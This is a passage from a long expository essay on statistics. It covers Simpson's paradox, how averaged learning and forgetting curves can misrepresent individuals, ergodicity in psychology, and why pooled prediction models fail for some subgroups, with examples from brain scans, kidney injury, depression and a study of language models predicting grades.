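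Dong and colleagues accept the marbles as a genuine case but doubt their practical importance. If size had nothing to do with which bag a marble went into, a difference this large between the bags would occur less than one time in a million. If somebody sorted the marbles by size and colour, the example has a causal explanation after all.

They think other cases are a stronger challenge to Pearl, who attributes the paradox to confounding. In one, selfish animals have more offspring than altruistic ones in each of two groups, but fewer overall because most altruists live in the group where everyone breeds more. A few founders could have produced that imbalance by chance, without a common cause. Another case involves total cholesterol, which includes one type that promotes heart disease and another that protects against it. In their invented data, total cholesterol is unrelated to disease overall,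 but higher totals go with more disease among people with similar levels of the protective type. Neither the pooled nor the split figures give a single effect of total cholesterol, because the effect depends on which type rises.

Branden Fitelson suggests that people confuse two readings of the evidence. On the first, we already know that a patient is a woman and then learn that she was treated. In Simpson's original table, this raises her estimated chance of recovery, since 44% of treated women recovered, compared with 40% of untreated women. On the second, we learn both facts together, which lowers the estimate, since 56% of the other patients (14 of 25) recovered. Reversals can occur only on the first reading. On the second, if being a treated man and being a treated woman each raised the chance of recovery, being treated would have to raise it too. People may rely on the first reading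 while expecting it to rule out reversals, as the second does.

Neither Fitelson's account nor the marble account uses causal language. Their supporters count this as an advantage because the definition of the paradox doesn't mention causes, but that is weak evidence about how people think. Fitelson has proposed a better test, using cases where the treatment slightly influences which group people belong to. Pearl's principle doesn't rule out a reversal in these cases, so if people were still surprised by one, this would count against his explanation. In existing experiments, knowledge of causes, statistical training and strong motivation all help people with such problems, which doesn't clearly favour any of the accounts.

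### Which group does a person belong to?

Men, 60-year-olds, smokers and people who exercise may each have a different rate of heart disease, and a 60-year-old man who smokes and exercises belongs to all four groups. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which rate to use for him the reference class problem.

For estimating effects, the causal diagram narrows the choice of figures. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that a cause must raise the probability of its effect among people who are alike in all the effect's other causes. This would rule out average effects, which John Dupré defended in 1984. The back-door criterion supports Dupré, since it requires closing the back-door paths but not holding every other cause fixed. If a drug harms only people who were born prematurely, and they are no more likely than others to take it, its average effect is still a fact about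 the population. A population with more premature births would have a different average effect, and that average would be equally genuine.

Splitting the data into finer groups doesn't necessarily bring us closer to the true effect. When further splits keep reversing an association, as in Pearl's example of smoking and grades, the correct answer can alternate between the finer and the coarser figures.

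With unlimited data, any attribute related to the outcome could improve a forecast for one person. In practice, splitting people by more attributes soon makes the groups too small. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a study of 100,000 people would average about 98 per group. With 20 attributes, the study would have about ten groups for every person. A forecaster has to stop splitting at some point, and the best point depends on how much the groups differ and how many people are in each.

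## Does an average curve or correlation describe any individual?

A population can be split until each group is a single person or animal, measured many times. Psychologists often lack repeated measurements of each person, so they average over people and treat the result as if it described what happens within each one. But an average curve can have a shape that no individual's curve has, and a correlation across people can differ in size or even sign from the correlation within each person.

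### Sudden learners and smooth averages

Suppose that a light signals food. Each rat ignores the light until it learns this on one particular trial, and from then on it goes to the feeder whenever the light comes on. On each trial, 5% of the rats that haven't yet learned do so. After t trials, the share of rats responding is 1 − 0.95^t, which is 51% after 14 trials and 90% after 45.

A plot of this average is the textbook learning curve, steep at first and then levelling off, although no rat learned gradually. The height of the curve is the share of rats that have already jumped. The average would look identical if each rat's chance of responding had instead risen gradually according to the same formula.

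*The learning curve* (Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, 2004) tested whether animals learn gradually or abruptly. It reanalysed individual records from several standard experiments, in which pigeons pecked at a lit key that signalled food, rabbits blinked at a warning signal, rats visited a feeder or ran a maze, and mice swam to a hidden platform. To measure abruptness, Gallistel and colleagues fitted each animal's record with a Weibull function, an S-shaped curve with separate parameters for when responding starts to rise, how steeply it rises and where it levels off. Most animals went abruptly from the untrained level to near their final level, often in a single step, and the timing of the step varied widely between animals. The paper concluded that the group curve can't show how fast animals learn, and recommended recording when each animal starts to respond.

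Later work supports the idea that an average curve can hide how individuals learn, but not the idea that every individual learns in a sudden jump. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, mice learned their way through a complex maze to a water port. Their average curve was smooth, but each mouse improved quickly at a different time, and at least half abruptly changed how they found their way. Harris fitted Weibull functions to data from rats learning to approach a feeder. Responding often began late but then rose relatively gradually.

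Harris also found that a second model fitted each rat equally well. In that model, learning grows smoothly from the first trial, but the rat responds only once learning passes a threshold. Even in an individual record, therefore, a sudden change in behaviour is weak evidence of a sudden change in what the animal knows.

Researchers can keep the advantages of averaging by first aligning the learners' scores. The psychologist Hayes proposed the backward learning curve, which sets each learner's moment of success as block 0 and averages across learners backward from there. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports a test of this method on simulated learners who each improved suddenly. The ordinary average rose gradually, while the backward curve showed the jump. But the method can exaggerate jumps. If block 0 is the start of a run of good scores, the block before it must have been worse, so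 some of the rise would appear even among learners who improved gradually.

### Which shapes survive averaging?

Murray Sidman warned in 1952 that a group curve may not match the shape of any individual's curve. William Estes agreed in 1956 that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average, but he defended group curves as a way to test theories. A theory of how individuals learn limits what shape the average curve can have, so an average with a different shape is evidence against the theory.

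Estes also sorted curves by what averaging does to them. Suppose that person i's score at time t is $a_i + b_i f(t)$, where f is the same function for everyone. The average score is then

$$\bar a + \bar b\, f(t),$$

which has the same shape, with the average parameters. Straight lines survive for this reason, as do logarithmic curves of the form a + b log t. An exponential curve $e^{-\mu t}$ doesn't survive if the rate μ differs between people, because μ sits inside the exponent.

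An average curve can make learning seem to slow down even when each learner improves at a constant rate. Consider two learners who both start out making errors on every item. The fast one has a rate of 1 per hour, which removes 63% of the remaining errors each hour, and the slow one has a rate of 0.1 per hour, which removes 9.5%. Their average error falls by 36% in the first hour but by only 9.5% in the eleventh, because by then nearly all the remaining errors are the slow learner's.

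### From exponentials to a power law

With many learners, the average can follow a power function, in which errors fall with a fixed power of time. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, give an exact case. They assume that learning rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with shape a, scale b and mean ab. The average error is each learner's error weighted by how common that learner's rate is:

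$$\bar p(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\mu t}\,\frac{\mu^{a-1}e^{-\mu/b}}{\Gamma(a)\,b^a}\,d\mu = \frac{1}{\Gamma(a)\,b^a}\int_0^\infty \mu^{a-1}e^{-\mu(t+1/b)}\,d\mu.$$

The last integral equals $\Gamma(a)/(t+1/b)^a$, so the gamma functions cancel and leave

$$\bar p(t) = (1+bt)^{-a}.$$

The average error shrinks at a relative rate of ab/(1 + bt), which starts at the mean learning rate and falls towards zero. If a and b are both 1, the average error after nine hours is 10%, but a learner with the mean rate of 1 would make errors on only about 0.01% of items. The average curve therefore describes the average learner very poorly.

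The average follows this function exactly only if the rates have a gamma distribution, and stays exponential only if they are identical. But quite different distributions come close to the same function. Murre and Chessa show that when rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or follow the right half of a normal curve, the average error soon becomes proportional to 1/t. The shape of the average is therefore weak evidence of how the rates vary. The match requires some learners with rates near zero. When every rate is close to some positive minimum, the average stays close to an exponential.

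The effect can appear even in small samples. Murre and Chessa simulated experiments in which every participant followed a noise-free exponential over 20 learning episodes. A power function fitted the average better than an exponential did once there were more than a few participants.

This result bears on a long dispute about the power law of practice. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued in 1981 that the time people take to do a task falls as a power function of how often they have done it, and theorists built models of skill to explain why. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort challenged the law in *The power law repealed* (2000) by comparing power and exponential functions on 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every set of unaveraged data, while averaging shifted the results towards the power function.

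Averaged forgetting curves raise the same problem. One analysis of more than 200 studies, most of which averaged data across participants, found that the proportion remembered after time t was close to 1/(1 + t). If that curve comes from averaging exponentials, forgetting rates must follow an exponential distribution, and many participants should show almost no forgetting. Murre and Chessa find this plausible because laboratory studies often test people too soon for them to forget much. Researchers can check this prediction in individual records.

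Averaging simulated forgetting curves causes little distortion when their slopes are normally or uniformly distributed and the scores contain no noise. The distortion can become large when noisy scores reach the top or bottom of the scale.

Even one person's data may not be enough to tell an exponential from a power function, because a student's score is usually an average over items. If some foreign words are easier than others, and each word follows its own exponential, the student's overall curve can look like a power function. Murre and Chessa also accept that power laws may arise in other ways. They showed that averaging alone can produce a power law, but the individual data of Heathcote and colleagues are better evidence that it did so in studies of practice.

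The table gives the main results of Murre and Chessa's later paper, *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023).

| Individual curves | Average curve |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| Exponential | Tends towards a power function |
| Power | Tends towards a log power function |

The last row follows from the same integral, because a power function $(1+t)^{-\mu}$ is an exponential in $\log(1+t)$. Averaging it over gamma-distributed rates gives $(1 + b\log(1+t))^{-a}$. The paper also examines geometric averaging, which averages the logarithms of the scores. The geometric average of exponential curves is also exponential, because the logarithm of $e^{-\mu t}$ is linear in $t$. However, a single score of zero makes the geometric average zero.

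### Ergodicity

A correlation across people can have the opposite sign within each person. For example, fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones, but any given typist makes more errors when typing faster.

Differences between people mirror changes within a person if the process is ergodic. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give two conditions for this. The process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that these quantities are the same for every person. In a spreadsheet with 100 people in the rows and 100 days in the columns, any row would then have the same statistics as any column. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone would have to be a smoker for 20% of their life.

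Homogeneity can fail because people's slopes differ or because only their averages do. In one of Hamaker and Schuurman's examples, some children try harder after feeling in control of their schoolwork while others relax, so their slopes differ, as in the office with music. In another, a drink makes everybody less anxious by the same amount, but people who drink more are more anxious in general. Only the averages differ, and the trend across people is the opposite of the trend within each person, as with coffee and test scores. A process can therefore be non-ergodic even when everyone responds in the same way.

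A correlation taken across people on a single day mixes both kinds of variation. *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* expresses it as a weighted sum. Let $r_B$ be the correlation between people's long-run averages and $r_W$ the correlation between their daily deviations from those averages. If shares $k_x$ and $k_y$ of the variance in the two variables lie between people, then

$$r = \sqrt{k_x k_y}\;r_B + \sqrt{(1-k_x)(1-k_y)}\;r_W.$$

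Unlike the weights for slopes, these add up to 1 only when the two shares are equal. If differences between people made up 90% of the variance in extraversion but only 10% of the variance in time spent with friends, both weights would be 0.3. Correlations of 0.8 between people and 0.8 within them would then give a correlation of only 0.48 on any one day.

### Correlations in six repeated-measures studies

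*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) compared the two kinds of correlation in six existing datasets, five on mood and symptoms and one on heart rate. In the first dataset, 78 people rated their feelings on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Of these, 43 had an anxiety disorder or depression.

Fisher and colleagues calculated two sets of correlations from each dataset. For the first, they correlated two variables across one person's occasions and repeated this for every person. For the second, they took one occasion from each person, correlated the same variables across people, and repeated this for many occasions. The table shows the average of each set, with its standard deviation in brackets.

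| Variables | Within one person | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Positive and negative mood, personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
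| Positive and negative mood, depression trial | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Positive and negative mood, mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Calm positive and negative mood, Dutch volunteers | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Energetic positive and negative mood, Dutch volunteers | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

By Fisher and colleagues' count, the averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons, all about positive and negative mood. The heart-rate averages also look close, but the gap between them widened once the researchers removed the influence of each measurement on the next. In all nine comparisons, the individual correlations were two to four times as spread out as the group correlations. The researchers call this a difference in variance in their abstract, but the figures are ratios of standard deviations, so the variances differ by a factor of about 4 to 16.

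That ratio is less informative than it looks, because it depends on sample size. With 78 people, a correlation of 0.71 has a standard error of about 0.06 from chance alone, not far below the observed group spread of 0.08. Samples a hundred times larger would cut this error to a tenth and make the ratio much more extreme, even if people differed no more than before. Fisher and colleagues also warn that only 68% of individual correlations fall in a range that, going by the group data, should contain 99.7% of them. But that range reflects the uncertainty of a group estimate, which isn't meant to predict how much people differ.

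More importantly, the correlation between depressed mood and worry varied widely among individuals, from −0.11 to 0.89. Each person gave about 130 ratings, so chance error explains little of this spread. Without that error, the standard deviation would still be roughly 0.2. Assuming a correlation of 0.71 for everyone would be badly wrong for many of the people in the study.

*Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that some people showed no link between fear and avoidance and a few showed a negative one, although every correlation across people was positive. Fisher and colleagues ask whether exposure therapy, which has patients face what they avoid, works for people without the link. The correlations can't be used to tell, because they show only whether fear and avoidance rise together, not what happens to fear when a patient stops avoiding.

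Other studies support the same conclusion. Mood disorders are associated with higher average levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study of 30 people in which the link between daily mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of more than 4,000 children while they pressed buttons and sometimes had to stop themselves. In many brain networks, the association between reaction time and activity across children differed from the association within each child, and in some it had the opposite sign. However, the two analyses used somewhat different brain measures. The analysis across children used the difference in activity between stopping and responding, while the analysis within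 each child used the signal from trial to trial.

### How strict does the condition need to be?

Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied to Fisher and colleagues that an all-or-nothing test is too strict. Group results may apply to individuals after researchers account for how people differ or change. In the drinking example, subtracting each person's average anxiety and consumption leaves a relation that is the same for everyone.

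Random assignment can partly account for differences between people without anyone measuring them. Adolf and Fried note that the result then applies to the average person. In the lung cancer trial, the average result was of little use to many patients.

In *What ergodicity means for you* (2024), Hunter, Zachary Fisher (not the Aaron Fisher of the 2018 paper) and Geier make the stronger claim that processes within people are independent of differences between people. They support it with simulations, mathematical results and data from published studies. In a simple model of this independence, each score is the sum of a person's stable level and a daily deviation. The levels of two variables can have any correlation and their deviations any other, so knowing the first correlation puts no limit on the second.

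This is compatible with Adolf and Fried's reply. The two correlations do not have to match mathematically, but they can, as they roughly did in four of Fisher and colleagues' nine comparisons. Repeated measurements can show whether they match, but many psychologists seem not to check. Speelman, Parker and colleagues examined articles in three highly cited journals and found that the vast majority drew conclusions about individuals from group averages.

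### Are averages only demographic trivia?

*[draft] Generalizing from average*, a draft post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argues more broadly that when people vary a lot, an average mainly reflects how many of each kind were in the sample. Its main example is the hypothesis that language shapes thought. If this is true of some people and false of others, an experiment on a large group measures the ratio between them, which the draft dismisses as "useless demographical trivia". Studying one person closely would at least show one way thought can work.

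In the comments, the draft's author compares such averages to the average weight of a stable atomic nucleus across all the elements. Physicists could calculate this number, but they would learn nothing about physics from it. Another commenter links to a note on how little a typical published correlation predicts, which Kennaway's calculation also shows.

Psychologists have had the same argument. Lamiell contends that research on individual differences is "psychodemography", and makes the same criticism of experiments that compare groups. The reply *Adoption of population-level statistical methods did transform psychological science* describes the change in its title as "for the better".

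The complaint is right about the smooth curve of the sudden learners, which is just a count of how many rats have learned so far. It is also right about the pooled slope in the office, which changed with the share of staff who liked loud music. But facts about a population can still be useful. A school that must set one course length for everybody needs to know how many pupils will have learned the material by the end. The nucleus comparison also depends on physicists being able to tell which element they have. When nobody can tell what type a person is, the average is still the forecast with the lowest squared error. A single case can prove that something happens, but it can't show how often. One commenter asks where our expectations about a new person would come from, if not from people we have already met.

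The most technical reply on LessWrong is that inference is possible only when averaging is possible, so the way to handle hidden structure is to "average ALL the things". The argument relies on sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information in the data about a model's parameters. For a normal distribution, the averages of x and x² are enough. Fitting a separate line to each group requires the averages of x, y, x² and xy within every group.

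This is too strong as a theorem. Under some technical conditions, only exponential families of distributions have summaries that stay the same size as the data grow, and statisticians also draw sound conclusions from medians and ranks. It still works well as practical advice. In the office with equal groups, average output is the same at every volume, but average squared output is higher at extreme volumes, which shows that volume affects at least one person's output.

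When half the rats respond on a trial, the proportion that respond on both that trial and the next depends on how they learn. If each rat learns suddenly, the proportion is about half. If each rat instead has about a one-half chance of responding on each trial, and its responses are otherwise independent, the proportion is about a quarter. This proportion is also an average over rats, but it can distinguish the two theories when the learning curve can't.

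A single day's survey can't show the correlation within each person, however it is summarized, because it records no changes over time. Even with repeated measurements, individual estimates can be too noisy to use. If a person's true correlation is 0.4, an estimate from 18 independent occasions has a standard error of about 0.2, which is as large as the real differences between people in the study of worry and mood.

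## What happens when one prediction model is used on a varied population?

When a pooled model predicts badly for one group, fitting a separate model for that group may help, depending on why the pooled model fails. The table lists four possible causes.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | The predictors work differently in this group, and the model uses a compromise | A separate slope for the group |
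| Different averages | The model mistakes a difference between groups for a trend within them | A separate intercept for the group |
| Too few data | The training data contain too few similar cases | More cases, or better use of other groups' data |
| Noisier outcomes | The outcome depends more on things that nobody measured | Better predictors or more reliable measurements |

A separate model for a group can fix hedging or different averages if the group is large enough, but it makes a shortage of data worse and can't reduce noise. Studies of exam grades, brain scans, kidney injury and depression show that these causes can be hard to tell apart.

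### Examples from the wrong group

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked language models to predict university students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from records of how long the students studied, slept and socialised. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Without examples in the prompt, several models did worse when they reasoned for longer, because their predictions came to depend less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Adding the records and grades of 8 or 16 other students to the prompt largely fixed this.

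The researchers altered the data to produce Simpson's paradox, to test whether examples could also mislead. In the altered data, students who studied more had higher grades overall (r = 0.63) but lower grades within each group (r of about −0.96). The table shows the root mean squared error, in grade points, for examples from different sources.

| Source of the examples | Error |
|---|---|
| The same group as the student | 0.2 to 0.25 |
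| A mixture of groups | 0.5 to 0.65 |
| A different group | 1.2 to 1.5 |

Hedging can't explain the largest errors, because those prompts contained examples from only one group. The most likely cause is the difference in group averages. The three coffee drinkers from earlier show the same ranking. A line fitted to Ann's test scores matches them perfectly, but it underestimates all of Ben's scores by 14 points and all of Cara's by 28, even though coffee has the same effect on everyone. A line fitted to all three people has a root mean squared error of about 5.

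Increasing the models' reasoning from about 100 tokens (pieces of words) to 20,000 made no noticeable difference. The data were artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But a stronger model would face the same difficulty, since it couldn't learn one group's average from another group's examples.

### People who don't fit the profile

Differences in group averages are harder to recognise when nobody has defined the groups in advance. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used brain scans to predict whether people would score high or low on tests of abilities such as memory, vocabulary and reasoning. The predictors were measures of functional connectivity, or how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together.

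The main sample contained 129 people scanned at Yale, with a wide range of ages and psychiatric diagnoses. The researchers repeated the analysis with 163 people from a study at UCLA and 664 healthy people from the Human Connectome Project. They predicted each person's result with a classifier trained on other people from the same sample, and did this 100 times with different training subsets.

At Yale, the predictions were better than chance for 14 of the 16 tests. Average accuracy was 68% with the best type of scan for each test. The classifiers were nearly always right about most people and nearly always wrong about a smaller group. They tended to fail for the same people on tests of similar abilities, and regardless of what those people were doing in the scanner.

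The people the classifiers got wrong often didn't fit the sample's typical profile of a high or low scorer. Among people the classifiers usually got right, those with more education tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.48). The classifiers often failed for people who had little education but scored high, or a lot of education but scored low. Age, race and head movement during the scan showed similar patterns. The classifiers had no data on race, but at Yale and in the Human Connectome Project they often predicted low scores for high-scoring participants who weren't white, and high scores for low-scoring white participants.

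This suggests that connectivity predicts scores partly because it reveals a person's age, education or other attributes, which go with higher or lower scores on average. The profile also depends on who is in the sample. Mental illness went with lower scores at Yale and UCLA, but symptoms were unrelated to scores in the Human Connectome Project, which had recruited healthy people. Connectivity was still related to most of the scores after the researchers controlled for the recorded attributes, so the profile doesn't fully account for the relationship. They also warn that the tests may be biased, in which case even a model that predicted scores perfectly could be wrong about people's abilities.

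Greene and colleagues go further and conclude that the misclassified people need a different model. Their evidence is that a classifier trained on the misclassified people in one dataset worked for the misclassified people in another, while a classifier trained on the correctly classified people did worse than chance for them. With its predictions reversed, the second classifier was right 64% of the time between the Yale and UCLA datasets, and 76% between Yale and the Human Connectome Project.

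The same results could appear if a single rule held for everybody. Suppose a brain measure has a correlation of 0.5 with test scores and there are no hidden groups. By Kennaway's calculation, using the measure to guess whether people score above or below average would give the wrong answer for a third of them. Those people have either a high measure and a low score, or a low measure and a high score. A model trained only on them would learn a downward slope, and it would be right about every misclassified person in a second dataset, even though the true slope is upward for everyone.

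The repeated errors are also weak evidence that brain and score are related differently in the misclassified people, because similar models will keep getting someone wrong if their score is unusual for their brain measure. The link with education is more informative, because it wouldn't appear if connectivity were unrelated to education. In any case, a separate model for misclassified people wouldn't help with a new patient, because a doctor would need the patient's score to choose between the models.

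A follow-up paper, *Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis* (O’Neill, Pax and colleagues, 2025), has the same weakness. They studied 92 patients with early psychosis, and their classifiers were wrong more than half the time for 32 to 38% of them, depending on the test. When they applied a model built from the well-classified patients to the misclassified ones, its predictions correlated with the actual scores on three measures of cognition at −0.29, −0.62 and −0.03. Selecting patients by whether the classifier failed would tend to produce negative correlations even if the same rule held for all patients.

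O'Neill and colleagues also found signs of a typical profile. Low scorers were harder to classify if their parents had higher social status, and high scorers were harder to classify if they had taken antipsychotic drugs for longer. But they tested eight attributes in each group, and about one of these 16 comparisons would look significant by chance. Controlling for parents' status reduced the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores only from 0.30 to 0.26, so differences in parents' status explain little of the model's success.

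### Predictors that weaken in a subgroup

A study of hospital patients gives better evidence of hedging. In *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, one day ahead. They used 1,892 variables from the records of 76,957 stays at a hospital in Kansas. Kidney injury occurred in 9.4% of the stays.

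They compared a pooled logistic regression, which they call the global model, with a personalised model for each patient. To build each personalised model, they selected the 10% of training cases most similar to the patient and adjusted the global model's coefficients to fit those cases. Reusing what one model has learned as the starting point for another is called transfer learning.

The main comparison covered 20 high-risk subgroups, defined by why patients were admitted. The researchers measured how much each of the global model's top 20 predictors improved AUC in each subgroup, compared with the hospital as a whole. The improvement was smaller in 240 of the 400 predictor-subgroup pairs, and across all 400 it fell by an average of 47%. With only these predictors, the global model had an AUC of 0.61 in the subgroups and the personalised model had 0.65. With all the variables, the AUCs were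 0.75 and 0.79.

A predictor can weaken in a subgroup just because its values vary less there. For instance, age can't separate high-risk from low-risk patients very well if they are all between 70 and 80, even if each extra year adds as much risk as it does elsewhere. But Liu and colleagues found that several of the predictors that changed most had similar distributions in the subgroups and in the hospital as a whole.

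Some effects also seemed to differ in size or direction. In the personalised models, the average coefficient for blood calcium was more than seven times as large for heart surgery patients as the average across subgroups. Among patients admitted with septicaemia and similar infections, kidney injury affected 16.6% of those under 45 and 13.4% of those over 65, although earlier studies had suggested that kidney injury caused by infection was more common in older patients. Hedging therefore probably explains part of the global model's poor performance.

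Separate models for each of the 20 high-risk subgroups had an average AUC of 0.75, no better than the global model, which suggests that hedging was not the only problem. The researchers also tested 20 patient groups from earlier kidney research, five of which appear in the next table.

| Patients | Stays (with kidney injury) | AUC, global | AUC, separate | AUC, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
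| Liver transplant | 240 (121) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Heart surgery | 1,803 (466) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Knee replacement | 1,398 (57) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 2,306 (349) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Over 65 | 16,609 (1,759) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Separate models did well for heart surgery and liver transplant patients, who resemble one another and differ from most other patients. The separate model for knee replacement patients did little better than chance. That group had only 57 cases of kidney injury, very few for a model with 1,892 variables. Sepsis patients vary more from one another, and a separate model for them also lost accuracy.

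Starting each high-risk subgroup's model from the global coefficients raised the average AUC from 0.75 to 0.78, close to the personalised model's 0.79. The subgroups therefore seem to have needed different coefficients but had too little data to estimate them from scratch.

The researchers write that global estimates for such varied patients "cannot be trusted", which seems too strong for an AUC difference of 0.04. Across all patients, the difference was only 0.02. They tested the method at one hospital and only on patients whose kidneys worked normally at admission. Their global model gave each variable the same coefficient for everyone. A more flexible pooled model could give calcium more weight after heart surgery, so the study doesn't show that each patient needs a personal model.

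### When separate models don't help

People with depression tend to move around less and stay at home more, so researchers have tried to detect depression from phone location data. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on 57 students at one American university and 5,262 people across the United States. For two weeks, an app asked all of them about their mood and symptoms. The researchers used 170 measures from the location records, such as distance travelled, time spent at home and regularity of routine, to predict who had at least mild depression.

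The AUC was 0.82 for the students and 0.57 for the national sample. The researchers fitted and tested a new model in each sample, so the lower national AUC didn't come from applying a model fitted to students to other people. Adding step counts and demographic details raised the national AUC only to 0.60.

They then split the national sample by gender, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and whether people lived in urban or rural areas, and by pairs of these attributes. Separate models for these subgroups had an average AUC of 0.52, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. The smallest subgroups had only about 50 people, which is too few for 170 measures, but models for the larger ones did no better. Grouping people by similar movement patterns didn't help either, and neither did more flexible pooled models, which could have learned that the same movements mean different things in different groups.

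The results therefore offer little support for the idea that the pooled model compromises between the recorded groups. A shortage of data on minorities doesn't explain the results either, because the model's accuracy across 197 subgroups was unrelated to subgroup size (r = −0.003). People in rural areas were the only category that appeared repeatedly among the subgroups with the lowest accuracy.

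Müller and colleagues point out that location data don't show why someone is at home. The person might be depressed, have flu, work from home or look after children. These reasons could define hidden groups, with the model's predictions a compromise between them, or they could just be noise. We can't tell which from the data. Students at one university share a campus and a set of rules, so an unusual pattern of movement may be a better clue to their mental health than it would be in a more varied population.

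The high AUC for students is also uncertain. The paper reports 0.82 ± 0.03, but that margin comes from repeatedly splitting the same 57 people into training and test sets. If half of them were depressed, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.06 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.93, still well above 0.57. However, adding step counts and demographic details lowered the students' AUC to 0.72, which suggests that the models were overfitting. The student data also come from the spring term of 2020, when Covid-19 disrupted campus life, while data collection for the national sample ended in February.

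Newer studies have not established what causes the drop, partly because many still rely on young people. Participants in *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (2025) had an average age of 23, and 78% were female. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (2026) included only college students, and too few of them to fit separate models by gender.

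A year-long study, *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (2026), instead predicted each person's daily symptoms. Predictions from phone and wearable data improved on a simple personal baseline for only some participants. The study concludes that no single set of behaviours is likely to predict symptoms for everyone. The result fits the idea that the signs of depression differ between people, but the data may also have been too noisy to improve predictions for the other participants.

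### Noisier outcomes

A model can have larger errors for one group even if it describes both groups correctly. Suppose y = x + noise in two groups, and a pooled model has learned the correct slope of 1. In the first group, x and the noise each have a variance of 1. In the second, x has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 2.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 2 |
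| Correlation between predicted and actual outcomes | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The model's squared error is higher for the second group, but so is its correlation. This doesn't involve hedging or a difference in averages, and collecting more data on the second group wouldn't reduce the error there.

Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues found a similar conflict in data from 3,892 white and 844 Black American adolescents (*Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, 2026). They used functional connectivity to predict 36 measures of behaviour, such as impulsivity and attention problems, and had at least modest success with 20. The squared error was larger for Black participants on 18 of these 20 measures, but the correlation was higher for them on 15.

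Their simulations suggest that differences in variation could explain this. When two groups followed the same rule, more variation in one group's outcomes raised the squared error and lowered the correlation for that group, while more variation in its predictors raised the correlation. In the real data, 27 of the 36 behaviour measures varied significantly more among Black participants, and three varied more among white participants. Fields and colleagues attribute such differences to unequal exposure to stress and access to support, not to anything inherent in race.

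Earlier researchers often blamed this kind of gap on having too few Black participants in the training data. Fields and colleagues note that balancing the training data doesn't fully remove the gap, and that even models trained only on Black Americans have predicted worse for Black participants than for white ones. These findings fit noisier outcomes better than a simple shortage of data. However, the simulations show only that unequal variation can produce such a gap, not that it did here. The real groups may also differ in how connectivity relates to behaviour, and all the new data come from a single study of adolescents.

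## When does a shared model predict better than separate ones?

A shared model often predicts better than separate ones because it estimates fewer numbers from more data. Separate models predict better only if the groups differ enough, and have enough data, to outweigh that advantage. This helps explain why splitting patients into small groups sometimes made predictions of kidney injury worse.

### Bias and variance

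Suppose a school district wants to estimate the average test score at each of its many schools. The schools' true averages have a variance of 0.04 around the district average, and pupils' scores have a variance of 1 around their own school's average. The district has scores for n pupils at each school.

If it uses the district average for every school, the squared error is 0.04 on average. This error is due to bias, because it comes from ignoring real differences between schools, and testing more pupils wouldn't reduce it. If the district uses each school's own average instead, there is no bias, but the estimate depends on which pupils took the test. Its variance is 1/n. In general,

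$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A school's own average is therefore the better estimate only if 1/n is less than 0.04, which requires more than 25 pupils. With 10 pupils, its squared error is 0.1, which is 2.5 times the error from ignoring the differences between schools.

The same trade applies to regression. Each coefficient that a model has to estimate adds about σ²/n to its squared error on new cases, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of cases. Splitting the data into k equal groups and fitting p coefficients in each one raises the total cost from pσ²/n to kpσ²/n. Separate models therefore predict better only if

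$$\text{loss from hedging} > \frac{(k-1)\,p\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

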